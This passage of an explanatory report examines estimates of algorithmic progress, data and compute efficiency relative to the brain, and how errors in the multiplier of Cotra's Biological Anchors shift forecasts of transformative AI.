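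The author bases this argument on the pattern in these experiments. Easy improvements such as the automata may save both data and computation, but once developers have used them up, further savings in data will require more computation. World models, replay and planning, which the author considers the main missing pieces, all use more computation on each real experience. So human data efficiency is not evidence for an undiscovered algorithm that saves orders of magnitude of both data and computation.

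Byrnes accepts that a brain could resemble a language model with 100 trillion parameters, which would explain both its data efficiency and why no machine yet matches it. He doesn't believe it does, because brains keep learning throughout life, don't learn by imitation in the way language models do, and have circuits that look nothing like a transformer's. He says he expects low requirements mainly because of his view of which computations the brain performs, and less because of its data efficiency.

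The disagreement over how much computation the brain performs matters because it affects how we explain the brain's data efficiency. In the worked example, the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, learns from far fewer words than the illustrative model, and uses 100 times fewer FLOP. Trading data for computation along a scaling curve can't produce both savings at equal capability, because a compute-optimal model can reduce its data only by using more computation. If the 10¹⁵ estimate is right and the brain is at least as capable as the model, the brain must have a better algorithm or better priors. If the brain instead runs at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, it uses as much computation as the model, and much of its data efficiency could come from doing more computation on each word.

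Training a system on one Nvidia 4090 card over 18 years, the length of a childhood, would require an algorithm that runs on about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is within the range of mechanistic estimates for the brain. Training it in one year would require an algorithm that uses about 18 times less computation in total, equivalent to a brain running at 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s over 18 years, which is below that range. Byrnes's guess therefore requires either a low estimate of the brain's useful computation and a long training run, or an algorithm more efficient than the brain's.

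The author's minimum is not high by current standards. A thousand such cards would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, a fifteenth of what Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. Both sides could therefore accept that human-level AI needs less computation than existing training runs have used.

The two views could be tested by measuring the total computation, including all replay, simulated experience and synthetic text, that the first system to learn as much as a person from a person's amount of experience uses to do so. For a year of training, about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP would support Byrnes, and 2.5 × 10²⁴ or more would support the author, at least until someone found a method that needed less computation.

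A smaller test could give an earlier sign. One example is forming questions correctly after training on 50 million words, which models have so far failed to do. If the first methods to pass use less computation than today's BabyLM entries, it is possible to save data and computation together well beyond a factor of 1.6. If they pass only by using thousands of times more computation, and years of further work don't reduce that amount, the author's view becomes much more likely.

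## The historical record of improving algorithms

The computation a human-like learner will need depends partly on how much algorithms can improve, and past improvements are evidence of this. Researchers measure these improvements by choosing a level of performance, such as a certain accuracy at labelling photographs, and recording how the training FLOP needed to reach it fall over time. If the best method needs 10²⁰ FLOP one year and 10¹⁹ a few years later, algorithmic efficiency at that level has risen tenfold. Multiplying the FLOP a developer uses by this gain gives effective compute, the FLOP the old method would have needed for the same result.

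Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 1.3-fold to 20-fold a year. Poor data explain some of the spread, but researchers also hold different things fixed, and some count better training data or cheaper arithmetic as better algorithms.

### Image recognition

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained six leading image classifiers, dating from 2012 to 2019, until each reached the accuracy that the AlexNet network achieved in 2012. The 2019 network, EfficientNet-B0, needed 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet. Across all six, the computation required halved about every 16 months.

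The 44-fold gain is an unusually clean measure of algorithmic efficiency in training. Every network learned from ImageNet, the same collection of labelled photographs, so better data can't explain the gain. Better chips can't explain it either, because it is measured in operations. It therefore came from better architectures and better optimisation, the procedure that adjusts the parameters.

The AlexNet result covers only one fairly easy target. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander cites later research in which progress appeared to be an order of magnitude faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers had already found most of the savings. Cotra, who relied mainly on the AlexNet result, had instead assumed slower progress than it showed, reasoning that researchers improve fastest on narrow tests that they can optimise directly.

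Algorithms had also improved steadily in older fields. Hernandez and Brown cite a 2013 survey by Katja Grace that covered chess, Go and physics simulations, among other problems. The gains from better algorithms were typically 50% to 100% as large as those from better hardware. Grace considered these estimates optimistic, because people are more likely to notice and measure problems on which progress is fast.

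In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to published ImageNet results to separate algorithmic improvements that let a network reach a given accuracy with less computation from those that let it do so with fewer images. They attributed most of the progress to improvements that save computation, which they estimated halve the computation required every nine months (95% confidence interval: 4 to 25 months). Most of this progress therefore doesn't show that machines were learning from less experience.

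### Language models

Anson Ho and colleagues applied a similar method to hundreds of language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They estimated that the FLOP needed for a given prediction error halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Over roughly a decade, this compounds to a reduction of about 22,000-fold.

A gain like this can come from using parameters better or using data better. Suppose new methods make each parameter worth g old ones and each token worth h old ones. A new model with N parameters and D tokens then performs like an old one with gN parameters and hD tokens, so

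computation saved = 6(gN)(hD) ÷ 6ND = g × h

The two gains multiply to give the total gain in algorithmic efficiency, which follows from the identity for training FLOP. A tenfold gain with g = 2 and h = 5 saves as much computation as one with g = 5 and h = 2, but the first includes a much larger gain in data efficiency.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho reports that the team's fit attributed most of the gain to data efficiency. Small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of it to parameter efficiency instead, though the total stayed fairly stable. One likely reason for the unstable split is that developers enlarged their models and datasets together, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Even a large estimated gain in data efficiency (h) would not prove that models had become better learners, since cleaner text would also raise it.

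The total is also uncertain, because the fit assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any given time, which Ho now calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill argues that this assumption could make the estimate too high or too low, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the factor of 22,000 to individual inventions. They ran ablations, experiments that remove one component from a small model and measure how much more computation it needs to reach the same error. Most of the components they tested reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements together, including the switch from LSTMs (an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time) to transformers, reduced it by a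 factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7, so some of the improvements overlap. Even with estimates from other papers for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokenizers, the total was below 100.

Their explanation for the missing gains is that transformers' advantage over LSTMs grows with computation. Suppose the part of the error that training can reduce falls in proportion to 1/C^p for an old algorithm and 1/C^q for a new one, where C is training FLOP. Setting the two errors equal gives

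old FLOP ÷ new FLOP = constant × C^(q/p − 1)

where C is now the FLOP used by the new algorithm. If the exponents are equal, the saving is the same at every scale. If q is 1.4 times p, using a thousand times more computation increases the saving about 16-fold, even if nobody invents anything in the meantime.

In the experiments, the transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at one level of error and 29-fold at a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this to the scale of 2023 models, about 10²² FLOP, and got a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. It has three parts:

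- a factor of 352 from replacing LSTMs with early transformers
- a factor of 3.7 from following Chinchilla's advice on dividing computation between parameters and data, instead of an earlier rule that made models too large
- a factor of 2.6 from everything else they counted

The first two account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Their total falls short of 22,000 by a factor of about 6.5, and the difference could come from better data, better tokenizers, smaller inventions or errors in the exponents.

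The pattern is plausible, but the total is much less certain. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM results cover less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates over about five orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers well but have done little similar work on LSTMs, which might not fall behind as quickly with better settings.

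If the pattern is right, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline used to measure it. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs rises 63% a year, but they are always about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as a residual, the rise in capability that growth in training computation doesn't account for. Economists estimate productivity in the same way. This method can't detect whether an algorithm becomes more useful as training runs grow. If it does, part of the benefit of that growth is counted as algorithmic progress.

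The size of this error depends on the interval between the models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the company reports about a 3.3-fold gain. But if it had tested the 2026 algorithms at the 2025 scale, it might have found only a 2.5-fold gain. Comparing each model with the previous year's therefore inflates the rate much less than comparing every model with an LSTM from 2012.

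Which figure a forecaster should use depends on whether the computation used in training keeps growing. If it does, developers get the larger gain. If regulation or a shortage of chips or power stops that growth, part of the measured algorithmic progress stops too.

### Benchmarks in place of prediction error

People care more about what a model can do than about its prediction error, but most benchmarks become too easy within a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale of capability. They then related a model's capability C to its training FLOP F:

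C = k ln F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with computation, and b is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k from families of models that Meta had trained with the same recipe at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The FLOP needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

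This estimate depends heavily on k. Using only the Llama 2 family gives a factor of 4, and using only Llama 3.1 gives 20. The estimates range from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. They also assumed that k stays the same as algorithms change, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute.

The sixfold yearly improvement includes gains from better architecture, optimisation and data, and some of the gains from post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger model, because the count would omit the computation that went into the stronger model.

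A cruder method, which can go badly wrong, is to compare the training computation of models with similar capability. In an example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training computation. If that monthly improvement continued for a year, efficiency would rise by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives the pretraining loss of the company's models, which is their error in predicting text before any post-training. Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to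 train.

Kaplan gives no yearly rate, but the limit on computation is informative. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024, so most of the 2026 Claude models used at most 2.6 times as much. More training computation can explain only a small part of the improvement between them. (According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic's count includes reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards successful answers. Computation for experiments and synthetic data may fall outside it.)

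Kaplan's figures also show how much the choice of performance measure matters. Three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, all had a pretraining loss of 0.279, but they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's version of an index based on Ho and colleagues' scale. The loss didn't reflect these gains because Anthropic made them after pretraining.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that, across 13 OpenAI models, loss on the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. But 机器之心 reports that the capability index didn't accelerate nearly as much. Nor does the faster fall in loss imply a sevenfold gain in efficiency, which can't be calculated without the FLOP used to train each model.

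### Better learners or better lessons

Ho's own best guess is that, counting post-training, the training computation needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. He finds this hard to reconcile with how little the designs have changed. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-2 are both transformers, but at tenfold a year DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The two possible explanations are gains that grow with scale and better data.

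Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of the improvement credited to algorithms came from better training data. Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Llama 2, but performs far better. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to training data that is larger and much closer to what the benchmarks test. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 saw huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. AI companies also pay billions of dollars for examples written by experts, which suggests that data makes a substantial difference. Millidge acknowledges offering no detailed evidence and proposes testing the claim by training an old and a new model design on both old and new data, with the same amount of computation.

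Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a larger version of that experiment. They took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models from combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. Changing only the data, from the 2019 collection to the 2025 one, reduced the computation needed 12-fold, while changing only the recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, reduced it 3.7-fold.

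These factors don't simply multiply. The product would be about 44, but Patel and Han's joint estimate of 1.57-fold a year comes to only about 15-fold over the six years. They describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. In FLOP, though, they seem to overlap considerably, as the components in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations did. (Noise in the scores may account for some of the difference.)

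Which data counts as better also depends on the benchmark. Models trained on the Pile, a 2020 collection that includes computer code, research papers and court opinions, did worse than those trained on the 2019 collection of web pages. Patel and Han think this is because much of the Pile is of little use for multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The ranking could easily be different on a test of coding.

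They also give several reasons why data may matter less at the frontier. Small models have little capacity, so removing junk from their training text helps them more than it would help a large model. Strict filtering also leaves too little text for frontier developers, who would have to repeat it many times. And many improvements to model recipes don't save FLOP in a small run but keep a very large run from failing, so an experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP can't measure their value for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

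Patel also argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that data must be driving most of the progress, because open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. A competitor can collect data by querying a leading model, but can't copy its architecture or training tricks that way. The short gap is weaker evidence than the experiment, because published papers and employees who change jobs can also spread methods quickly, and Ho notes that distillation doesn't explain all of the catching up by Chinese developers.

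There is also evidence that data isn't the whole explanation. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older web datasets differed in FLOP efficiency by no more than a factor of three, although the creators of one newer dataset claim a tenfold gain. The 44-fold gain on ImageNet involved no change of data. But Gundlach and colleagues' own experiments measure error in predicting a fixed kind of text, so they could not have detected the benefit of training on text closer to what the benchmarks test. Their results are therefore compatible with Patel and Han's. At small scales, data contributed more than model design to benchmark scores between 2019 and 2025, and nobody has published a comparable experiment at frontier scale.

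The distinction between better data and better learners matters more for comparisons with brains than for forecasts of computation. Better training text can reduce the FLOP a developer needs, but it doesn't make the model a more efficient learner, just as a better textbook doesn't give a student a better brain. Of the gains that Patel and Han measured, only the 3.7-fold gain from model recipes, or about 1.24-fold a year, is clearly an improvement in the learner.

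### Distillation and cheaper arithmetic

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks that several popular figures describe different things that happen to be similar in size. He estimates that better learning algorithms, apart from the transformer itself and the best way to scale it, have improved training efficiency less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 1.3-fold a year. He excludes methods for handling long texts, which he considers important but can't quantify.

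One figure Byrnes discusses is a roughly threefold yearly fall in the computation needed to run a model of given quality. He attributes most of this to distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. As the largest models improve, so do the small models that learn from them, and a small model soon passes a quality threshold that used to require a large one. This is a gain in architectural efficiency and in the efficiency of running a model. It can look like a gain in training efficiency too, because the training figure for the small model usually leaves out the computation used to train the larger one. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model BERT while using 3% of its training computation. A developer who wanted DistilBERT would still have had to train BERT first, so distillation gives little help to developers trying to reach a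 new level of capability.

In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed that algorithmic progress had reached about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that this counts some hardware gains twice. For example, a company might use 60% of its chips' peak speed, then buy so many more chips that connecting them lowers this to 40%. If its engineers get it back to 60%, the company could claim a 1.5-fold improvement in algorithms. But a forecaster who has already counted the new chips at 60% should not count that gain again. Similarly, software that uses a new chip's low-precision arithmetic lowers the price of each operation, but doesn't reduce how many operations the model needs. Byrnes notes that he has never trained a language model and may have misunderstood what Amodei meant.

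A small language model called nanochat shows how these gains combine. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes roughly divides this 600-fold saving into four factors:

- 6 from cheaper hardware
- 2.5 from running the same operations faster on that hardware
- 5 from better learning algorithms
- 8 from better data

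Only the last two reduce the FLOP needed for a given capability. Together they reduce it 40-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year, the same pace Hernandez and Brown found for image classification. This split is a guess, but it shows how a 600-fold fall in cost can include only a fivefold improvement in the learner.

### From a rate to a gap

A forecaster who starts from the brain needs to know how many more FLOP a machine uses than a brain to reach the same capability:

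gap = (machine's FLOP) ÷ (brain's FLOP)

Studies of algorithmic progress measure how the numerator changes. Dividing the gap in one year by the gap in another cancels the brain's FLOP entirely, so the rate is the same whether the brain performs 10¹³ or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. For the same reason, the rate contains no information about how large the gap is. If the gap is G and the machine's efficiency improves r-fold each year, it closes in

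years = ln G ÷ ln r

The table applies this to a gap of 100, chosen only for illustration.

| Estimate | Gain per year | What the gain includes | Years to close a gap of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Up to 1.3 | Architecture and optimisation since the transformer | At least 18 |
| Patel and Han | 1.57 | Model recipes and filtering of data, at small scale | 10 |
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7 | Architecture and optimisation, for images | 8.5 |
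| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | Mostly architecture, with gains that grow with scale | 6.2 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2.5 | Savings in computation, for images | 5 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8 | Everything but computation that lowers prediction error | 4.4 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | Everything but computation that raises benchmark scores, without distilled models | 2.6 |

The times in the last column would all halve if the gap were 10 and double if it were 10,000. If machines already need fewer FLOP than brains for some task, the same trend would extend their lead. Finding out which of these is true requires an estimate of the brain's FLOP and a comparison of a machine with a person at equal capability, rather than more years of data on machines.

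A forecaster also has to assume that the rate of improvement applies to the capability in question. The rate for reaching AlexNet's accuracy may not hold for running a company or doing research. Progress will slow as an algorithm approaches the minimum computation the task requires, and nobody knows how far above that minimum brains or machines are.

Trends in FLOP also can't be used to measure trends in data efficiency. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens in 2020, and the largest Llama 3.1 model on 15.6 trillion in 2024, about 50 times as many. Over those years, the FLOP needed for a given capability fell rapidly, while the difference between the number of words used to train a leading model and the number a person hears grew much larger. This doesn't show that machines became worse at learning from data, because the newer model is also far more capable.

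## Which efficiency the multiplier should measure, and how mixing them moves the date

Most terms in a forecast that starts from the brain already account for some way in which machines are less efficient than people. The efficiency multiplier should contain only what the other terms leave out, because anything more is counted twice or in the wrong units. Since the anchors have different terms, each needs a different multiplier.

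### What each anchor leaves to the multiplier

In Cotra's neural network anchors, training takes F × H × K × P^α FLOP, and the multiplier appears only in F:

F = (brain's FLOP/s) × (multiplier)

The constants K and α come from training runs of real models, so they already reflect how much data machines need. The horizon, H, accounts for slow feedback. The parameter count, P, is calculated from F by a separate conversion, at about 30 FLOP per parameter per second. The condition for when a developer can afford the run has separate terms for better algorithms since 2020 and for the price of computation.

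The multiplier should then measure only computation while running, which is the number of FLOP per subjective second that a model built with 2020 methods performs, relative to a brain of the same capability. Because P depends on F, a larger multiplier also increases the model's parameter count and the data it needs. That increase is right only if the extra computation comes from extra parameters. If a model instead uses the same parameters more often, F rises while P stays the same, and training FLOP rise in proportion to F instead of F^1.8. The genome anchor works this way, because the genome fixes P.

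The lifetime anchor has no separate terms for data, horizon or size. It starts with the 10²⁴ FLOP that a brain performs in 32 years, and the multiplier has to cover everything that separates a machine's training from a person's:

multiplier = (ratio of FLOP per second of experience) × (ratio of seconds of experience)

The multiplier is the ratio of total training FLOP. It should include data needs and any extra learning that makes up for the priors a baby is born with. Cotra notes that the anchor doesn't specify the model's size. A model could require 10²⁷ FLOP because it performs 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second for 100 lifetimes, or 10¹³ for 100,000 lifetimes.

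Neither multiplier should include energy per operation. The market price developers pay for computation already covers electricity and chips. Including the energy gap in the multiplier would count energy twice and give it far too much weight, since electricity is a small part of the price.

| Source of inefficiency | Where it belongs in the neural network anchors | Where it belongs in the lifetime anchor |
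|---|---|---|
| More FLOP per second for the same work | Multiplier | Multiplier |
| More experience for the same skill | K and α | Multiplier |
| Slow feedback | H | Multiplier |
| Lack of inborn priors | K, α and H | Multiplier |
| More or fewer parameters for the same computation | FLOP per parameter | Multiplier, if it changes total FLOP |
| Algorithms older than those of the forecast year | Algorithmic gain since 2020 | Algorithmic gain since 2020 |
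| More joules per FLOP | Price of computation | Price of computation |

By this rule, data needs are a good reason to use a larger lifetime multiplier, but the comparisons with kidneys and hearts do little to justify a larger value for either multiplier.

### Rival ways to set the requirement

In 2022 Cannell proposed a rule with fewer parts. He argued that the capability of a well-designed network, biological or artificial, follows the total computation of its training:

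capability ∝ (operations per step) × (training steps)

The rule assumes that the network can store roughly as many bits as its training data contain. Cannell estimated a honey bee's lifetime total at 10¹⁷ operations, near AlexNet's 5 × 10¹⁷. His estimates were 2 × 10²² for a raven, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 10²⁵ for a person. He extrapolated the growth of training runs and gave about a 75% chance of human-level AI by 2032.

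In effect, this is the lifetime anchor with a multiplier of 1 and a brain that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. It uses the right notion for that anchor, total training computation, and needs no separate estimate of data efficiency. It can also be checked against existing models. In 2024, training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took nearly four times Cannell's total for a human, and the model didn't match people in all areas. This doesn't refute Cannell, who expected hardware to reach the brain's level before software caught up. But the rule gives only a weak prediction of the date, because it sets no limit on how long software may take to catch up.

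The rule also depends on ranking very different minds. Cannell first wrote that VPT, the Minecraft system that learned from online video, played as well as expert humans. An organiser of a Minecraft AI competition called this wildly false, and Cannell narrowed the claim to crafting diamond tools. The two then disagreed about whether VPT was as capable as a cat.

Cannell tested Cotra's formula against vision, where the comparison is somewhat firmer. He ranked CLIP, an OpenAI vision model trained with about 10²¹ operations, above the visual cortex of an owl monkey, which he estimated also uses 10²¹ operations over its period of learning. If that period is ten years, the cortex runs at about 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s. With the multiplier of ten and a one-second horizon, Cotra's formula then gives a training requirement of about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, some 3,000 times what CLIP used. CLIP came out in 2021, too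 soon after 2020 for better algorithms to explain much of this gap. The ranking is debatable, since classifying pictures is only part of what a visual cortex does, but the comparison suggests that the formula overestimates the compute needed.

Matthew Barnett, another forecaster, raised a problem with updating the 2020 multiplier. He assumed that transformative AI would take 10³² FLOP to train with 2023 methods and asked how much compute the finished model would need to run. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, training takes 120 × N² FLOP, so the model has about 9 × 10¹⁴ parameters and performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per token. Better algorithms will lower the FLOP per token, but how much depends on whether they save data or parameters. A hundredfold saving in training compute leaves the FLOP per token unchanged if it comes entirely from using less data, but cuts it by a factor of 100 if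 it comes entirely from using fewer parameters with the same amount of data.

The running multiplier therefore doesn't fall in proportion to training FLOP. Suppose algorithms improved threefold a year from 2020 to 2026, a total gain of 729. If the whole gain came from needing less data, the multiplier would still be 10. If it all came from making models smaller, F would have fallen by a factor of 729^(1/1.8), or about 39, and the multiplier would be about 0.26. Attempts to divide past progress between data and parameters have given unstable answers, so a forecaster can't say where in this range the multiplier now lies.

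The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses models that extend trends in what AI can already do, without reference to the brain, to estimate how much effective compute AI needs to take over a company's coding. One such trend is in the time horizon, which the evaluation group METR measures as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. He now thought the time horizon was doubling every 4 months rather than every 5.5, and that a horizon of one year would be enough rather than three. At four months per doubling, the lower requirement brings the date forward by about six months.

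The choice between one year and three sets how far AI still has to go, as the multiplier does in Cotra's forecast. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that no one knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They prefer to extrapolate the speed-up that AI gives software engineers. Kokotajlo put this at 2-fold in August 2026, assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and set the requirement at 20-fold. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028.

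Three months later, the forecast moved again after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even their most aggressive earlier forecast had given this less than a 4% chance by November 2026. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development.

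Forecasts of this kind don't need an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s, which can be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, and new evidence can correct them within months. They are less useful when AI systems don't yet do any of the relevant work, as in 2020. Self-reported speed-ups may also be too high. Most of the uncertainty in these forecasts is about how long the trend will last and what level of performance is enough, while most of the uncertainty in Cotra's is about the brain estimate, the multiplier and the horizon.

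### From a factor to a number of years

A mistaken factor moves the forecast date by the time that effective compute takes to grow by the same factor:

years = e × ln m ÷ ln g

Here m is the mistaken factor and g is the yearly growth in effective compute. The exponent e is 1 if the factor applies to total training FLOP, and 1.8 if it applies to F in the neural network anchors.

Cotra's assumptions about spending, prices and algorithms imply 2.5-fold growth a year after 2025. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's 2026 retrospective on the forecast, puts the growth Cotra expected at 3.6-fold a year and the actual growth at 10.7-fold. At these three rates, a tenfold increase takes 2.5, 1.8 and 1.0 years respectively.

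| Error | Change in required FLOP | Years at 2.5-fold | Years at 3.6-fold | Years at 10.7-fold | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50-fold energy gap put into F | 1,100 times too high | 7.7 | 5.5 | 3.0 | Too late |
| 50-fold energy gap put into the lifetime multiplier | 50 times too high | 4.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 | Too late |
| 100-fold data needs put into F | 4,000 times too high | 9.0 | 6.5 | 3.5 | Too late |
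| 100-fold data needs left out of the lifetime multiplier | 100 times too low | 5.0 | 3.6 | 1.9 | Too early |
| 2020 requirement treated as a 2026 requirement | 5 or 730 times too high | 1.7 | 1.2 | 2.8 | Too late |
| 2026 requirement reduced again for progress since 2020 | 5 or 730 times too low | 1.7 | 1.2 | 2.8 | Too early |

The 50-fold energy gap in the worked example is the difference in joules per FLOP between the brain and the chips. F includes this gap raised to the power 1.8, so the gap is counted almost twice. Rounding the exponent up to 2, as Cotra does, raises the delay to 6.1 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and 3.3 years at 10.7-fold. Starting from Ganguli's million-fold energy gap would make the forecast date 19 or 10 years too late at those respective growth rates, even with an exponent of 1.8.

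Miscounting data needs can push the date either way. The factor of 100 comes from GPT-3's training text, which equals 100 human lifetimes of reading. Leaving it out of the lifetime multiplier makes the date too early. In the neural network anchors, K and α already account for it, so adding it to F makes the date too late. Frontier models learn from 100,000 times as many words as people do, and using that factor instead would add 16 years at 3.6-fold growth or 9 at 10.7-fold.

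A smaller double count can occur within the lifetime anchor. Suppose a multiplier of 1,000 already includes all the data that a transformative model needs. A forecaster who raises it to 6,300 because a tenfold larger model needs 6.3 times as much data counts the effect of size twice. The mistake adds 1.4 years to the forecast at 3.6-fold annual growth and 0.8 years at 10.7-fold.

Errors about the year of the algorithms, by contrast, get larger when algorithms improve faster. The table's assumed rate of algorithmic improvement is 1.3-fold a year for the two lower growth rates, which compounds to about 5-fold over six years, and threefold a year for the highest, which compounds to 729-fold. A forecaster omits those six years of progress by keeping Cotra's 2020 requirement but counting algorithmic progress only from 2026, and counts them twice by measuring the requirement with 2026 models and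 then subtracting progress since 2020. Another mistake involves Barnett's distinction between data and parameters. Dividing F by the whole 729 reduces training FLOP by a factor of 729^1.8, about 200 times too much, which makes the date 2.2 years too early at 10.7-fold growth.

These figures all assume a single anchor and constant growth. F affects only the anchors with 75% of the weight in Cotra's forecast, so an error in F would usually move the overall median somewhat less than it moves a single anchor. The delay could be longer for the most demanding anchors, because an order of magnitude takes about four years once spending reaches Cotra's cap.

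The horizon can matter even more than these errors. Cotra describes a model in which a fraction q of the training data goes to the skills with the shortest horizon, the same fraction of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on. The average horizon is 4.4 years if q is 0.2 and 15 minutes if q is 0.8. That difference changes training FLOP by a factor of about 150,000, which moves the date by 9.3 years at 3.6-fold annual growth or 5.0 years at 10.7-fold. Nobody has measured q. A forecaster who raises the multiplier because machines are slow to learn long tasks also counts the horizon twice.

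### Scoring the 2020 forecast

*Biological Anchors* gives Cotra's results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In 2022, Cotra moved the median to 2040. In 2023, Davidson published an extended model in which AI speeds up its own development, and this moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

In 2025 John Crox compared the growth rates in Davidson's model with data that Epoch AI had collected since 2020. Alexander drew on this comparison in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026). He concludes that Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computation, but ignored the possibility of longer training runs. Their main error was in algorithmic progress, which they put at about 1.3-fold a year and Epoch AI measured at 3.0-fold. Together with 3.6-fold growth in physical computation, the measured rate gives total growth of 10.7-fold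 a year. The forecast total was also 3.6-fold, and on a logarithmic scale algorithms account for about 77% of the difference between the two totals.

The expected rate of 3.6-fold a year seems too high for the forecast as a whole. Alexander says the model had to cross about twelve orders of magnitude. Starting in 2020, this would take until about 2042 at 3.6-fold a year, ten years before Cotra's median. At 2.5-fold it would take until 2050, much closer to the median. Crox also gave 2.5-fold for Davidson's original model, against an observed rate of about 12-fold. The 3.6-fold rate may describe the years before 2025, when Cotra expected spending to rise faster.

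With 2.5-fold as the starting point, algorithms explain a smaller share of the error, about 57%. Correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress moves the date from 2050 to about 2036, and using the full 10.7-fold rate moves it to 2032. Alexander's main conclusion still holds, because a large part of the error came from the rate of algorithmic progress and not from the multiplier.

But the observed growth rates don't fully explain the later forecast that Alexander uses as support. He writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but Crox made two changes. The new growth rates moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also lowered the training requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP (with 2022 algorithms), based on his estimate that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. That change alone moved the date to 2032.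 With both changes, the model gave late 2028, and Crox settled on about 2030 after allowing for slower growth and a range of scenarios.

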